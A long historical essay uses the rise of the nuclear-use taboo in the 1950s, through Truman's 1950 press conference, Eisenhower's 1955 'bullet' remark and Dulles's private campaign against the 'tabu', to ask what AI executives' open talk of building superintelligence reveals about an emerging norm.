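# Open Talk of Using Nuclear Weapons in the 1950s and Open Pursuit of Superintelligence in 2024–2026

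## What a taboo is and how open talk can bear on one

On 16 March 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason why the United States should not use atomic weapons on strictly military targets, just as it would use a bullet. Within about a decade that kind of talk had become politically damaging for an American leader, and scholars now describe a taboo on using nuclear weapons. Today the heads of several AI companies say just as openly that they intend to build superintelligence, and some people wonder whether their openness marks an early stage, before a norm against building it has had time to form. The strength of that inference depends on what a taboo is and how much public statements can reveal about one.

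Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 to call for a prohibition, uses a slightly stricter definition that requires a system to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

Experts and government officials regularly compare such a system to the atomic bomb, usually to draw lessons from the Manhattan Project or Cold War deterrence, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. The comparison with 1955 is narrower because it concerns only what powerful people feel free to say.

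### Norm, stigma and taboo

The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity. A norm about nuclear weapons, for example, binds states, and perhaps only states that want others to think them civilized. A norm differs from a habit because people disapprove when someone breaks it, rather than merely being surprised.

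Stigma is lasting disapproval of an act or object that also harms the people associated with it. It can develop before anyone has agreed on a rule.

A taboo is an especially forceful norm. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, who wrote the standard account of the nuclear taboo, describes a taboo in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) as a prohibition that protects people from something they regard as dangerous. People expect awful or unknown consequences if anyone breaks it, and they come to take it for granted and stop weighing each case on its merits. The nuclear taboo also draws a bright line around all nuclear weapons. *The rise of the nuclear taboo, 1953–1960* (Tannenwald 2009) recounts how disapproval spread in the 1950s to every nuclear weapon, including small battlefield ones, which distressed Eisenhower and many of his advisers.

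What the nuclear taboo forbids is using nuclear weapons first. It does not forbid owning them or even preparing openly to use them, and the nuclear powers have never accepted it as law. Tannenwald also insists that the taboo is a belief about non-use and not the mere fact of non-use. A government might leave its bombs in storage because it has too few of them, or because it fears retaliation. Neither reason involves thinking that use would be wrong. The belief can also run ahead of the facts: American leaders were already speaking of a "taboo" in the early 1950s, when the record of non-use was only a few years long. (How much of the restraint since then comes from moral belief and how much from prudence is a matter of dispute; the political scientist Scott Sagan prefers to speak of a "tradition".)

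Another reason Finnemore and Sikkink separate norms from behavior is to avoid circular reasoning. If non-use were the only evidence for the taboo, researchers could not use the taboo to explain non-use.

The nuclear taboo is against using the weapons, whereas the rule that campaigners now propose for superintelligence would forbid building it. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would bind each party not to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" it. The October 2025 statement would leave ordinary AI legal and does not call for a general pause, according to the commentary *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*. Eisenhower's remark was about using nuclear weapons, so 1950s talk about whether to build a bomb may be the closer match for what AI companies say now.

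### How a norm takes hold

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a successful norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, norm entrepreneurs (people or groups promoting a new norm) try to persuade a critical mass of states to adopt it. They usually need an organization to work from. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross and through it pressed governments to treat the wounded and those who nursed them as neutral. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary writing for the think tank RUSI, is a norm entrepreneur on superintelligence. He argues that no state has an interest in a technology nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition.

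If enough states accept the norm, it passes a tipping point and enters a cascade. Governments then adopt it quickly, often without much pressure at home, because they want legitimacy and the good opinion of their peers. Twenty states adopted women's suffrage between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more did in the next twenty years. The ban on anti-personnel land mines spread much faster. It had the support of 60 states by May 1997, and more than twice that number had joined by December.

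In the last stage, internalization, people stop arguing about the norm because they take it for granted. For example, few people today discuss whether slavery is useful.

This scheme is easy to misuse as a forecast. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of all states, with some states counting for more than others, but they derived that figure from norms that had already succeeded. They say that scholars have no theory of why norms tip and cannot specify in advance when one will. Many norms never do. The temperance campaign, for example, failed to reach a critical mass even though it shared many organizers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage. An "emergent" norm therefore has people pushing for it, but they may not succeed.

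Tannenwald's account of the nuclear case is less tidy. She finds four pathways by which the taboo developed, and they overlapped.

Churches, scientists and citizens' groups made the bomb a moral question and pressed governments to change their policies. After the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, such movements spread across North America, Western Europe and Japan. Fear of radioactive fallout from nuclear tests led to the largest protests.

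Pressure also came from rival governments. In what Tannenwald calls normative power politics, a state uses diplomacy and propaganda to delegitimize a weapon that gives its adversary an advantage. The Soviet Union kept proposing a ban on nuclear use through the 1940s and 1950s while it built its own arsenal. American officials saw this as propaganda, and it largely was, but the proposals still influenced them. Both superpowers felt they had to attend disarmament talks to look respectable, and the talks kept the case against the bomb in circulation.

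Individual leaders made choices that lasted. President Harry Truman refused to give the armed forces custody of the bomb and in 1946 put it under a civilian commission. He defended the decision by saying the country had to treat the weapon "differently from rifles and cannon and ordinary things like that".

Non-use, repeated often enough, also became an obligation, much as custom does in international law. On this pathway the original motive hardly matters. Each crisis that ended without a nuclear strike made a later strike look more like a breach. The Joint Chiefs of Staff understood this, and after the Korean War they worried about the precedent the war had set.

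Tannenwald thinks the nuclear taboo might have developed quite differently, or not at all, if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

### Why scholars treat speech as evidence

Scholars infer norms from how people talk when they expect to be judged, because norms, like interests and fears, cannot be observed directly. Finnemore and Sikkink's example is the American position on land mines in South Korea. The United States did not join the ban, but it took trouble to explain why Korea was a special case, which would have been unnecessary without a norm against mines.

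Officials can reveal as much about how they see a weapon by concealing its effects as by making excuses for using it. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the War Department tried to play down reports of radiation sickness. Tannenwald attributes this to worry that people might class the bomb with poison gas, which President Franklin Roosevelt had publicly denounced as inhumane in 1943. Officials would have had less reason to worry about that comparison if they had thought of the bomb as just another explosive.

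Public statements alone are weak evidence of a taboo, because governments say pious things they do not believe, and a researcher who collects such statements will find norms everywhere. Tannenwald addresses this partly by checking speech against institutions and conduct, such as treaties that narrow the room for nuclear use. Her better evidence comes from private records. In October 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained about the taboo in a closed meeting of the National Security Council and wanted it gone. His complaint is good evidence that the taboo existed because he disliked it and had no outside audience to impress.

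Before a norm against a practice exists, people don't defend the practice because nobody objects to it. Open argument occurs mostly between that stage and the point when the norm is fully internalized and the idea of violating it no longer comes up. For example, Tannenwald describes the Soviet Union as acting as if nuclear weapons did not exist during its long war in Afghanistan. Silence is therefore harder to interpret than speech, since it can occur at either stage. The difference is whether anyone still engages in the practice or proposes to.

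### Three readings of open talk

When someone with the power to do something drastic says publicly that he may do it, the statement is consistent with at least three situations.

Talk may be open because there is no stigma. This was roughly the case in August 1945, when Truman threatened Japan with "a rain of ruin from the air" and about 86 percent of Americans surveyed soon afterwards approved of the atomic bombings. In such cases the speaker gives few reasons, and most listeners do not ask for any. People who hope for a norm against superintelligence sometimes think the talk is open because disapproval has not yet formed. But talk is also open where disapproval never forms. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, expected the world to accept nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them, and a good deal of military history supported his view.

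A speaker may also talk openly to wear down an existing stigma, because saying a thing often and calmly is one way to make it ordinary. Such a speaker makes arguments, and these tend to be against a distinction that others draw. From 1953 until about 1958, Dulles led a campaign of this kind, insisting that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons was false. If Eisenhower's remark was part of that campaign, the stigma already existed when he made it, and the remark is an awkward precedent for the view that AI companies speak freely because no stigma exists yet.

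Open talk can also be a threat or an advertisement aimed at people other than the immediate listeners. A president who talks casually about atomic weapons may want Beijing or Moscow to hear. A chief executive who announces superintelligence as a goal may be thinking of investors and recruits. When Eddie Wu of Alibaba set out a roadmap toward superintelligence, it came with more than $53 billion of investment, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026). Talk of this sort is weak evidence for or against a stigma. A stigma can even make a threat more effective, since the horror of the weapon is part of what frightens the adversary.

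The last two readings can both be true of one sentence. Tannenwald considers the suggestion that Eisenhower and Dulles were mainly addressing adversaries to strengthen deterrence, but rejects it as the main explanation. She finds the evidence "overwhelming" that a primary purpose was to counter public revulsion at home and in allied countries. She can make this judgment because the minutes of closed meetings from the 1950s are now open. Far fewer private records are available for the AI companies, so the readings are harder to separate.

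### Four questions for any open statement

Some of the sorting is possible from public facts alone. Four questions do most of it:

1. Who spoke, and with what power to act?
2. Did the speaker present the act as routine, or defend it?
3. What did the statement cost?
4. What did the speaker say and do next?

The speaker's power to act comes first, because predicting something is different from intending to do it. Lieutenant General James Gavin wrote in a 1958 book that nuclear weapons would become conventional because they were cheap, effective and easy to handle. He was a well-informed enthusiast, but only the president could order their use. Similarly, an AI researcher who looks forward to superintelligence has less power to bring it about than a chief executive who can spend billions on it.

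A speaker who volunteers a defense expects an objection, as the American government did when it defended its use of mines in Korea. The defense can be evidence of stigma only if the expected objection is moral. A chief executive who explains why building superintelligence is not reckless is answering a moral charge, whereas one who defends the expense is answering shareholders.

The most direct test of a taboo is whether people lose something by breaking it, since stigma by definition harms those who bear it. That harm is easy to overestimate. A month after Eisenhower's remark, Senator Mike Mansfield, a Montana Democrat, attacked the administration's "dangerous new doctrine" of limited atomic war, according to the newspaper report *Use of Atom Weapons*. A speech by an opposition senator shows that disapproval existed, but not that the president lost anything because of it, as he would have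 if an ally had withdrawn its cooperation or his own officials had begged him to stop.

What happens after open talk can show whether the objections to it affected officials, and how deeply. By May 1957 Dulles was telling the National Security Council that world opinion was not ready to accept the general use of nuclear weapons in local conflicts. He still expected opinion to change, so he had given way without being persuaded. Dean Rusk, secretary of state under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, had taken the prohibition to heart. If the United States had ever used the weapons, he wrote later, "we would have worn the mark of Cain for generations to come."

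## Truman's remark of November 1950 and the Korean War

Rusk first faced the question of nuclear use as the State Department official responsible for the Far East during the Korean War, which the United States fought from June 1950 to July 1953. In November 1950 President Truman told reporters that his government was considering using the atomic bomb, and within days the British prime minister left for Washington. Truman's remark came more than four years before Eisenhower compared the bomb to a bullet. How the remark hurt Truman, and why, bears on whether a stigma already existed when Eisenhower spoke.

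### The press conference

Truman met reporters on the morning of 30 November 1950. Two days earlier General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea, had announced an "entirely new war" against some 200,000 enemy troops, including a large part of the Chinese army. Truman's prepared statement promised more money for defense and did not mention using the atomic bomb, which came up because reporters asked about it.

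According to the transcript, Truman's *The President's News Conference* (1950), he said he would take whatever steps the military situation required, and a reporter asked whether those included the atomic bomb. "That includes every weapon that we have," Truman answered. Asked whether that meant active consideration of the bomb's use, he said there had "always been active consideration of its use" and added, unprompted, "I don't want to see it used. It is a terrible weapon." He said it should not be used on innocent men, women and children.

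The questions moved on to aid for Yugoslavia, but another reporter soon went back to the bomb. "Always has been," Truman said again. "It is one of our weapons." He left the choice between military and civilian targets to "the military people", and said the commander in the field, who was then MacArthur, would have charge of the weapons, "as he always has".

The last answer was wrong, since by law only the president could order the bomb's use. The White House issued a correction two hours later, according to The Charlotte News. It stated that Truman had authorized nothing and that a field commander would control only the delivery of a weapon the president had already released. It did not withdraw the words about active consideration, but made them sound ordinary by saying that the government naturally considered all its weapons in wartime and that such consideration was "always implicit in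 the very possession of that weapon". The release included nothing like Truman's remark about a terrible weapon, and its tone was closer to Eisenhower's later language than anything Truman had said that morning.

In May 1950 Truman had said he would order the use of the bomb again if necessary (Otago Daily Times, *Truman Would Authorise Use Of Atomic Bomb Again If Necessary*, 1950). On 27 July, a month into the war, he said he was not considering it for Korea (Greymouth Evening Star, *Truman And The Atom Bomb*, 1950). His November answer contradicted that denial and came during a military rout.

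### Attlee in Washington

Americans received the remark with "approval, doubt and stunned surprise", according to a press report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. Congress was split, and Senator Owen Brewster of Maine wanted the bomb dropped on Chinese troop concentrations. The alarm was greater abroad. New Zealand's Wanganui Chronicle (1950) reported that the choice of weapons was up to the field commander, a point the White House had tried to correct.

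Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, went to Washington at his own request and met Truman six times between 4 and 8 December. The American position paper for the talks blamed "sensational" press coverage. It advised Truman to stress how much he wanted to avoid using the bomb, and to make no commitment that would restrict the United States.

Truman went further than his advisers wished. On 7 December he told Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether to put this in writing. According to the *Memorandum for the Record* (1950) by the American diplomat Philip Jessup, Truman said no, because writing a promise down did not make a man's word any better. The next day Truman stepped out of the final meeting to settle the public wording with Dean Acheson, his secretary of state, and other officials. One of them reminded him that a wartime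 agreement had required British consent, and that members of Congress had pressed hard to get rid of it. An aide then drafted two sentences to replace the promise.

Near the end of the joint communiqué (Truman Library, 1950), Truman said he hoped "that world conditions would never call for the use" of the bomb and wished to keep the prime minister "informed" of developments that might change the situation. American officials later asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with Washington but kept it in their own files. Canada, whose interests Attlee had also raised, was soon drawn into the argument over the difference between "inform" and "consult", according to the University of Toronto's *Truman-Attlee Discussions*.

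So the remark led to a diplomatic concession, though a smaller one than one might expect from Attlee's hurried trip across the Atlantic. Truman gave an assurance in private, and his officials withdrew most of it within a day.

### What Truman thought of the bomb

In private Truman did not talk about the bomb as "one of our weapons". In the spring of 1948 he told the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made and kept the bombs, "I certainly don't want to have to use them again, ever." In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Alex Wellerstein (2025) finds that Truman repeated the thought whenever military control of the weapons came up.

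The armed forces pressed hardest for custody on 21 July 1948, a few weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, asked Truman to hand over the entire stockpile. He argued that divided control could cause confusion in a surprise attack, and that men who might have to use a weapon needed to handle it first. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, replied that the bomb was "not simply another weapon", according to a record in the National Security Archive. The secretary of the air force then compared the military to salesmen who learn about their goods from customers' complaints. Truman gave him a "very fishy eye", according to Lilienthal's diary, and said, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." His comment about rifles and cannon came from the same speech. He turned Forrestal down two days later, and on 24 July Truman's public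 statement (1948) described custody as a proper function of the civil authorities.

Lilienthal was a party to this dispute and had reason to record what pleased him. Truman's decision supports his account, but Truman did not rule out using the bomb. That September he told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to make such a decision, but that he would make it if he had to. In January 1952, frustrated by the deadlock in Korea, he proposed an ultimatum to the Soviet Union, which he never sent, that would have meant "all out war" and the elimination of Moscow, Shanghai and other cities, according to Forces News.

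### Why no weapon was used in Korea

On 25 June 1950, the day the Korean War began, Truman asked whether American aircraft could destroy Soviet bases near Korea, heard that they would need atomic bombs, and ordered plans in case the Soviet Union entered the war. The historian Roger Dingman describes what followed in *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (1988). In July Truman sent bombers to Britain, and then ten more to Guam, with atomic bombs that lacked only their nuclear cores. He approved the second shipment three days after telling the public that he was not considering using the bomb. Attlee's cabinet had accepted the bombers in Britain on condition that both governments made the flight look routine.

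Private records from the weeks around the press conference show much less interest in using the bomb than the phrase "active consideration" implied. Military staffs studied the question, but Dingman concludes that Truman and his closest advisers did not seriously consider using the bomb in early December. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted Attlee told that there was "no intention" of using it except to cover an evacuation or prevent a major military disaster.

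The Joint Chiefs had practical reasons not to use atomic bombs in Korea. The United States had fewer than three hundred when the war began, and the chiefs wanted them for a possible war over Europe. They also saw few good targets in Korea and feared that an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere.

A shortage of bombs cannot explain why the United States did not use them at any point in the war, because the stockpile had grown to 1,187 by 1953. A shortage of targets is harder to judge as an explanation. MacArthur thought the bomb could cut off Chinese troops entering Korea, and a Johns Hopkins research group told him in March 1951 that there were many large targets. But exercises that autumn showed that massed troops were hard to find in time to hit them. Tannenwald's earlier article, *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), points out that whether officers saw targets tended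 to depend on whether they favored using the bomb. She suspects that Truman's distaste for the weapon had slowed planning for its use on the battlefield, which made targets look scarce. This is plausible but hard to test, since a small stockpile would also have slowed planning.

Allies and world opinion were the other restraint. In January 1951 a senior official called the bomb America's "political ace". Acheson answered that it was a "political liability", and that threatening to use it would "frighten our allies to death" without worrying the Soviets.

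Truman kept preparing for the possible use of nuclear weapons. In April 1951, with reports of enemy aircraft massing in Manchuria, the Chinese region bordering Korea, he transferred nine complete bombs to the air force for shipment to the western Pacific. No complete weapon had left the United States since 1945. He was about to dismiss MacArthur, who had publicly challenged his policy of limiting the war, and Dingman thinks the deployment helped win the Joint Chiefs' support for the dismissal. When Truman explained the dismissal on the radio, he warned China and the Soviet Union against escalating but did not mention the deployment. MacArthur's successor received authority to retaliate with atomic weapons if a major air attack came from outside Korea. No such attack came, and the bombs returned to the United States in June.

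Eisenhower took office in January 1953 more willing than Truman to use nuclear weapons, and he and Dulles complained in closed meetings about the "taboo" against using them. On 20 May the National Security Council approved a contingency plan for a large offensive that included atomic strikes on China. The plan needed about a year of preparation, and Eisenhower endorsed it only as the most likely course if circumstances forced a bigger war. He said he worried about Soviet retaliation against Japan, and a week earlier he had said that the United States "desperately" needed its European allies. The two sides signed an armistice in July.

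### The claim that threats ended the war

In January 1956 Dulles told *Life* magazine that he had brought about the armistice with an "unmistakable warning" to Beijing that the United States would use nuclear weapons. He said it was "a pretty fair inference" that the warning had worked. Eisenhower's memoirs give a similar account. Dulles was answering partisan critics at the start of an election year, and documents released since then do not support his claim well.

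Dulles supposedly sent the warning through Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, whom he met in New Delhi in May 1953. According to the American record, he told Nehru that if the talks failed the United States would probably make "a stronger rather than a lesser military exertion", which might extend the area of conflict. He added that only crazy people could think Americans wanted to prolong the war. When Nehru raised the danger again the next day, Dulles let the subject drop. He did not mention nuclear weapons in either exchange. The American ambassador in Moscow had instructions to avoid anything that sounded like an ultimatum.

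The timing also counts against the claim. Stalin died in early March, and on 30 March, seven weeks before Dulles saw Nehru, China gave ground on the return of prisoners of war, the main obstacle to a truce. Dingman concludes that Eisenhower's government made milder use of nuclear weapons than Truman's had. Tannenwald also doubts that threats had the effect Dulles claimed. A vague hint may still have had some effect, since Beijing knew that the United States had the bomb and knew Eisenhower's reputation, but Dulles claimed much more than that.

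### Moral disapproval or fear of a wider war

Truman had full power to act on his remark because the decision to use the bomb was his alone, though he confused matters by appearing to leave it to MacArthur. In the same answer, he presented the bomb as routine and objected to it on moral grounds. Nobody else had raised a moral objection, so his was probably sincere, or at least one he thought a president should voice. After the remark led to a correction, an uninvited visit from an ally and a considerable loss of trust, he avoided such talk. He kept moving bombers, but signaled his intentions through hints and leaks instead of statements.

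It is harder to tell what the critics objected to, but much of their anxiety in December 1950 was probably about a larger war. Attlee's own explanation was about war. He told the House of Commons of "a good deal of anxiety as to where events were leading us" (Hansard, 1950), and said the overriding purpose of the talks had been to prevent war, as the Otago Daily Times reported in *USE OF ATOM BOMB* (1950). The British reaction to MacArthur the following spring also suggests that the critics feared a larger war. In March 1951 he threatened to carry the fighting beyond Korea, and members of the Commons tabled a motion of no confidence in him even though he had not publicly mentioned the bomb.

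Other evidence concerns reactions to the bomb itself, apart from fear of escalation. On 8 November 1950, three weeks before the press conference, an officer in the State Department's Far East bureau warned that even if atomic bombing achieved exactly what conventional bombing did, its effect on world opinion could be vastly different. People saw the bomb, he wrote, as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". According to the University of Toronto's *Korea and the Atomic Bomb*, Canada's foreign ministry similarly distinguished on 3 December between the public's dread of the bomb and the military's view of it as "just another weapon", although the ministry also feared a third world war. After the remark, Asian and other non-Western officials told American diplomats that the United States was willing to use such methods "on Asians but not on Europeans". Fear of escalation does not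 account for this accusation of racism.

Both motives were therefore present, but the fear of war seems to have done more to bring Attlee to Washington. Moral disapproval influenced American policy mostly because officials expected a hostile reaction in other countries. Some officials later described scruples of their own. General Matthew Ridgway, MacArthur's successor, called nuclear use for anything short of retaliation or national survival "the ultimate in immorality", but he wrote that in 1967, when it was easy to say. General Gavin's 1958 book is better evidence that scruples mattered, because he wanted the bomb used. He blamed the failure to use it in Korea partly on a lack of "moral courage", meaning that other people's scruples had prevented it.

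## Eisenhower's "bullet" remark and the campaign behind it, 1953–1955

On 11 February 1953, three weeks after Eisenhower became president, General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the National Security Council that Communist forces had packed the area around Kaesong with troops and supplies. The area, some 28 square miles of Korea, had become a sanctuary during the armistice talks. Eisenhower proposed it as a good target for tactical atomic weapons. Bradley advised against raising the idea with the allies yet.

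According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), Dulles spoke of the moral problem of using the bomb and of Soviet success in setting atomic weapons apart from all others, a "false distinction" he wanted to break down. Eisenhower said that if allies objected to using atomic weapons, Washington might ask them for the three or more divisions it would need instead. He then ruled against discussing weapons with the allies at all.

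On 31 March the Council met with civilian consultants it had asked about the cost of its policies. Eisenhower admitted that Korea had few good tactical targets, but he thought atomic weapons would be worth using if they brought a substantial victory and a front line at the peninsula's narrow waist. One consultant, Deane Malott, the president of Cornell University, complained of public hysteria about the weapons and proposed using "a couple" in Korea anyway. Eisenhower replied that perhaps they should, but that the effect on the allies would be very serious because they expected to be the battleground in an atomic war. He and Dulles nevertheless agreed completely that the "tabu" around atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953). Dulles conceded that world opinion at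 the time prevented the United States from using an atomic bomb, and he called for every effort to change it.

The wording is from the summary that S. Everett Gleason, a Council official, wrote a week after the meeting. But Dulles complained about the taboo again that October, so the word was probably used in the meeting itself. Eisenhower and Dulles had therefore agreed in private that a prohibition existed, and that they wanted to be rid of it, two years before they spoke so casually in public.

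### A policy the Council would not publish

The administration also had a financial reason to treat nuclear weapons as ordinary ones. The federal deficit had reached $9.4 billion in fiscal year 1953, and Eisenhower's planners considered heavy government spending itself a danger to national security. They proposed relying more on nuclear weapons and bringing some troops home, a strategy known as the New Look.

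On 30 October 1953 Eisenhower approved the paper that set out this strategy, NSC 162/2. In paragraph 39b the National Security Council (1953) resolved that in the event of hostilities the United States would consider nuclear weapons "to be as available for use as other munitions". This was the core of conventionalization, the effort to have small nuclear weapons planned for and accepted as ordinary arms. The next clause barred making this policy public without further consideration by the Council, and officials were to seek the approval of friendly nations "as and when feasible". The Council also acknowledged that fear of a general war was "deeply rooted and widespread" among the allies.

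The State and Defense Departments soon disagreed about what paragraph 39b meant. Dulles's deputy, Walter Bedell Smith, gave Eisenhower the State Department's view in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President* (Smith, 1953). He wrote that the armed forces could now plan on having the weapons, but that no one had decided to use them in every war. An "atomic Pearl Harbor" would bring retaliation without question. In a limited war, the president would first have to consider whether atomic weapons might widen the fighting, lose the support of allies or increase the danger of an atomic attack by the enemy. Smith did accept moving most of the bombs from the civilian commission to the Defense Department, a change Truman had refused in 1948.

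Eisenhower wavered over using nuclear weapons. Jones (2008), in *Targeting China*, a history of American nuclear planning in East Asia, finds that in early October he wanted the allies' approval before using them in anything short of general war with the Soviet Union. On 3 December Admiral Radford, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed answering any new Communist attack in Korea with a massive atomic air strike. Eisenhower spoke of hitting the Chinese "wherever it would hurt them most, including Peiping itself". Dulles warned that all-out war with China would isolate the United States from its allies, and proposed an atomic strike confined to Korea and its surroundings. Eisenhower backed away from his suggestion in the same meeting. Jones thinks this was typical of him, because his military instinct was to use overwhelming force but his long experience of running coalitions held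 him back.

### Bermuda and the United Nations

The next day Eisenhower was in Bermuda for a conference with the British and French. Over lunch he told Prime Minister Winston Churchill that the United States would strike military targets with atomic weapons if the Communists broke the Korean truce. Eisenhower believed that Churchill agreed.

Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, was alarmed and wrote to Churchill that evening that the Americans were going beyond anything Britain had accepted, and that the Soviet Union would probably retaliate against American air bases in the east of England. Another British official thought that without a promise of consultation, Britain must seriously consider asking the Americans to remove those bases. Jones points out that the air force's plans for war with the Soviet Union depended on the bases.

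Dulles told the Council on 10 December that both allies had shown "very stubborn resistance" to any automatic use of atomic weapons. Churchill expected worldwide revulsion if the United States used them first, and Dulles concluded that American thinking was several years ahead of the rest of the free world. Eisenhower said that Churchill, in their last talk, had worried less about the use of the weapons than about an announcement. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 174th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records Eisenhower's summary of Churchill's view, which was that the Americans should plan to use the weapons if necessary but should not talk about it. The British papers that Jones cites show more anxiety about using the weapons than this summary suggests.

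The immediate reason for Churchill's worry about an announcement was that Eisenhower was about to fly to New York to address the United Nations General Assembly, and a threat to use atomic weapons would have fitted badly with his speech. *Atoms for Peace* (1953, Eisenhower Library text) proposed an international agency that would take uranium from national stockpiles and put it to peaceful use. Eisenhower also said in the speech that atomic weapons had "virtually achieved conventional status within our armed services", which was the administration's best-known public claim up to that time that these weapons were normal.

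The last four words limit the claim to the American forces. Eisenhower went on to say that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps could all put the weapon to military use, so he was describing how far it had spread among them, not telling the delegates to regard it as ordinary. A few sentences later he called the bomb a "dread secret". Still, his officials used the word "conventional" in private for a change they wanted the whole world to accept. Two days after the speech, he told the Council that it had encouraged small nations and that he did not want to let them down.

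On 12 January 1954 Dulles told the Council on Foreign Relations in New York that the way to deter aggression was to be ready to answer it "at places and with means of its own choosing", as quoted in Time's *Massive Retaliatory Power*. He defended the policy largely on grounds of cost. A country that had to prepare for every kind of war in every region, with old weapons and new, would end in "practical bankruptcy", according to the text in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The speech, which became famous as the announcement of "massive retaliation", concerned threats of great destruction, whereas the remarks of March 1955 were about small weapons and battlefields. The allies moved some way toward Washington's position during 1954. That December, Jones notes, NATO's governing council accepted a strategy of rapid, large-scale nuclear use against a Soviet attack in Europe.

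### March 1955

By then the United States was in a crisis over Taiwan, which Americans called Formosa. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists had retreated there after losing the Chinese civil war, and they still held several small islands close to the mainland. The Communist government in Beijing began shelling one of them, Quemoy, in September 1954. Early in 1955 the Nationalists abandoned the Tachen Islands with American help. Congress gave Eisenhower authority to use force to defend Formosa, and he reserved the decision whether to fight for Quemoy and another island group, Matsu.

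Dulles returned from a tour of Asia in early March. On 8 March he said in a broadcast speech that U.S. forces had new and precise weapons that could destroy military targets without endangering civilian centers. Two days later he told the Council that he had included the point at Eisenhower's suggestion.

At that meeting, on 10 March, Dulles said there was at least an even chance that the United States would have to fight in the area. He hoped to put off any clash until European parliaments had ratified the agreements that would bring West Germany into NATO. He also wanted urgent steps to create "a better public climate for the use of atomic weapons". Officers in the region had more or less convinced him that only atomic weapons would work against Chinese airfields, key railroad lines and gun emplacements. He warned that the country "might wake up one day" and find that hostile public opinion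 inhibited it from using such weapons. In that case the whole military program would need drastic revision, and the United States would have to build conventional and nuclear forces side by side. He thought the United States might need to use atomic weapons "within the next month or two", and said opinion in Asia was not at all ready for it.

Radford agreed. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 240th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), he said that the entire military structure rested on the assumption that atomic weapons would be used, and that the United States had too few air bases in the region to attack China effectively without them.

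On 15 March Dulles told reporters that he imagined the United States would use tactical nuclear weapons in any major military clash anywhere in the world. He meant them for military targets only, and argued that as their use became more likely, the use of the most powerful bombs became less likely. He would not say whether his answer covered Quemoy and Matsu. In a column The Charlotte News carried the same day, Stewart Alsop wrote that Pentagon plans for the islands included small atomic bombs if necessary, but that nobody had made a formal decision to use them.

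At Eisenhower's own news conference on 16 March, Charles von Fremd of CBS News reminded him of what Dulles had said and asked for comment, according to *President Eisenhower's Rational For Using Nuclear Weapons* (2019), a blog's reprint of a Politico article. Eisenhower first declined to predict the conditions of any particular conflict. He then said that in any combat where the weapons could be used "on strictly military targets and for strictly military purposes", he saw no reason why they should not be used "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

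In the rest of his answer, Eisenhower said the "great question" arose in places where one could not be sure of hitting only military targets. With that one qualification, he said of atomic weapons, "yes, of course, they would be used". The wording comes from the Pennsylvania Newspaper Archive's *Ike Says Atomic Weapons OK on Military Targets*, an Associated Press report in a student newspaper. The same page carries an Army announcement that 220 soldiers in 55 tanks would sit two miles from an atomic explosion in Nevada the next month, to show that tank crews could survive and fight in an atomic war.

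Vice President Richard Nixon went further on 17 March, telling an audience in Chicago that tactical atomic weapons were now conventional and that the United States would use them against the targets of any aggressor. He put much less emphasis on the limit to military targets. Within ten days, the three best-known members of the administration had publicly made much the same claim.

A week after the "bullet" remark, Joseph Harsch of the Christian Science Monitor read it back to Eisenhower and reminded him that in January he had said he could not conceive of an atomic bomb as a police weapon. Eisenhower thought the difference was simple, since a police action restored order while a war decided something by force. He said he knew of no reason, "whether the war is big or not", why an army should use a large explosion less freely than a small one, provided it could confine the weapon to military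 use. Like Truman in 1950, he then condemned in the same answer what he had just defended, calling atomic war "too horrible for man to endure".

Harsch asked whether Eisenhower would use nuclear weapons in a limited war over Quemoy and Matsu. Eisenhower said that he could not answer in advance, and that it was a "prayerful decision" a president might some day face, according to the transcript of *The President's News Conference* of 23 March 1955. In his memoirs, Eisenhower recalled assuring his press secretary beforehand that he would confuse the reporters if the question came up.

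### Fallout, senators and allies

The first objection came from inside the State Department, right after Dulles's press conference. Gerard Smith, his adviser on atomic energy, told him that small weapons did produce fallout, especially if the air force used them to crater airfields, as Dulles had suggested. Any nuclear weapon that bursts at ground level leaves radioactive debris nearby. Dulles replied, "I don't know where you get your information from," and said that others had advised him differently. Smith didn't argue further because people without the right security clearance were in the room.

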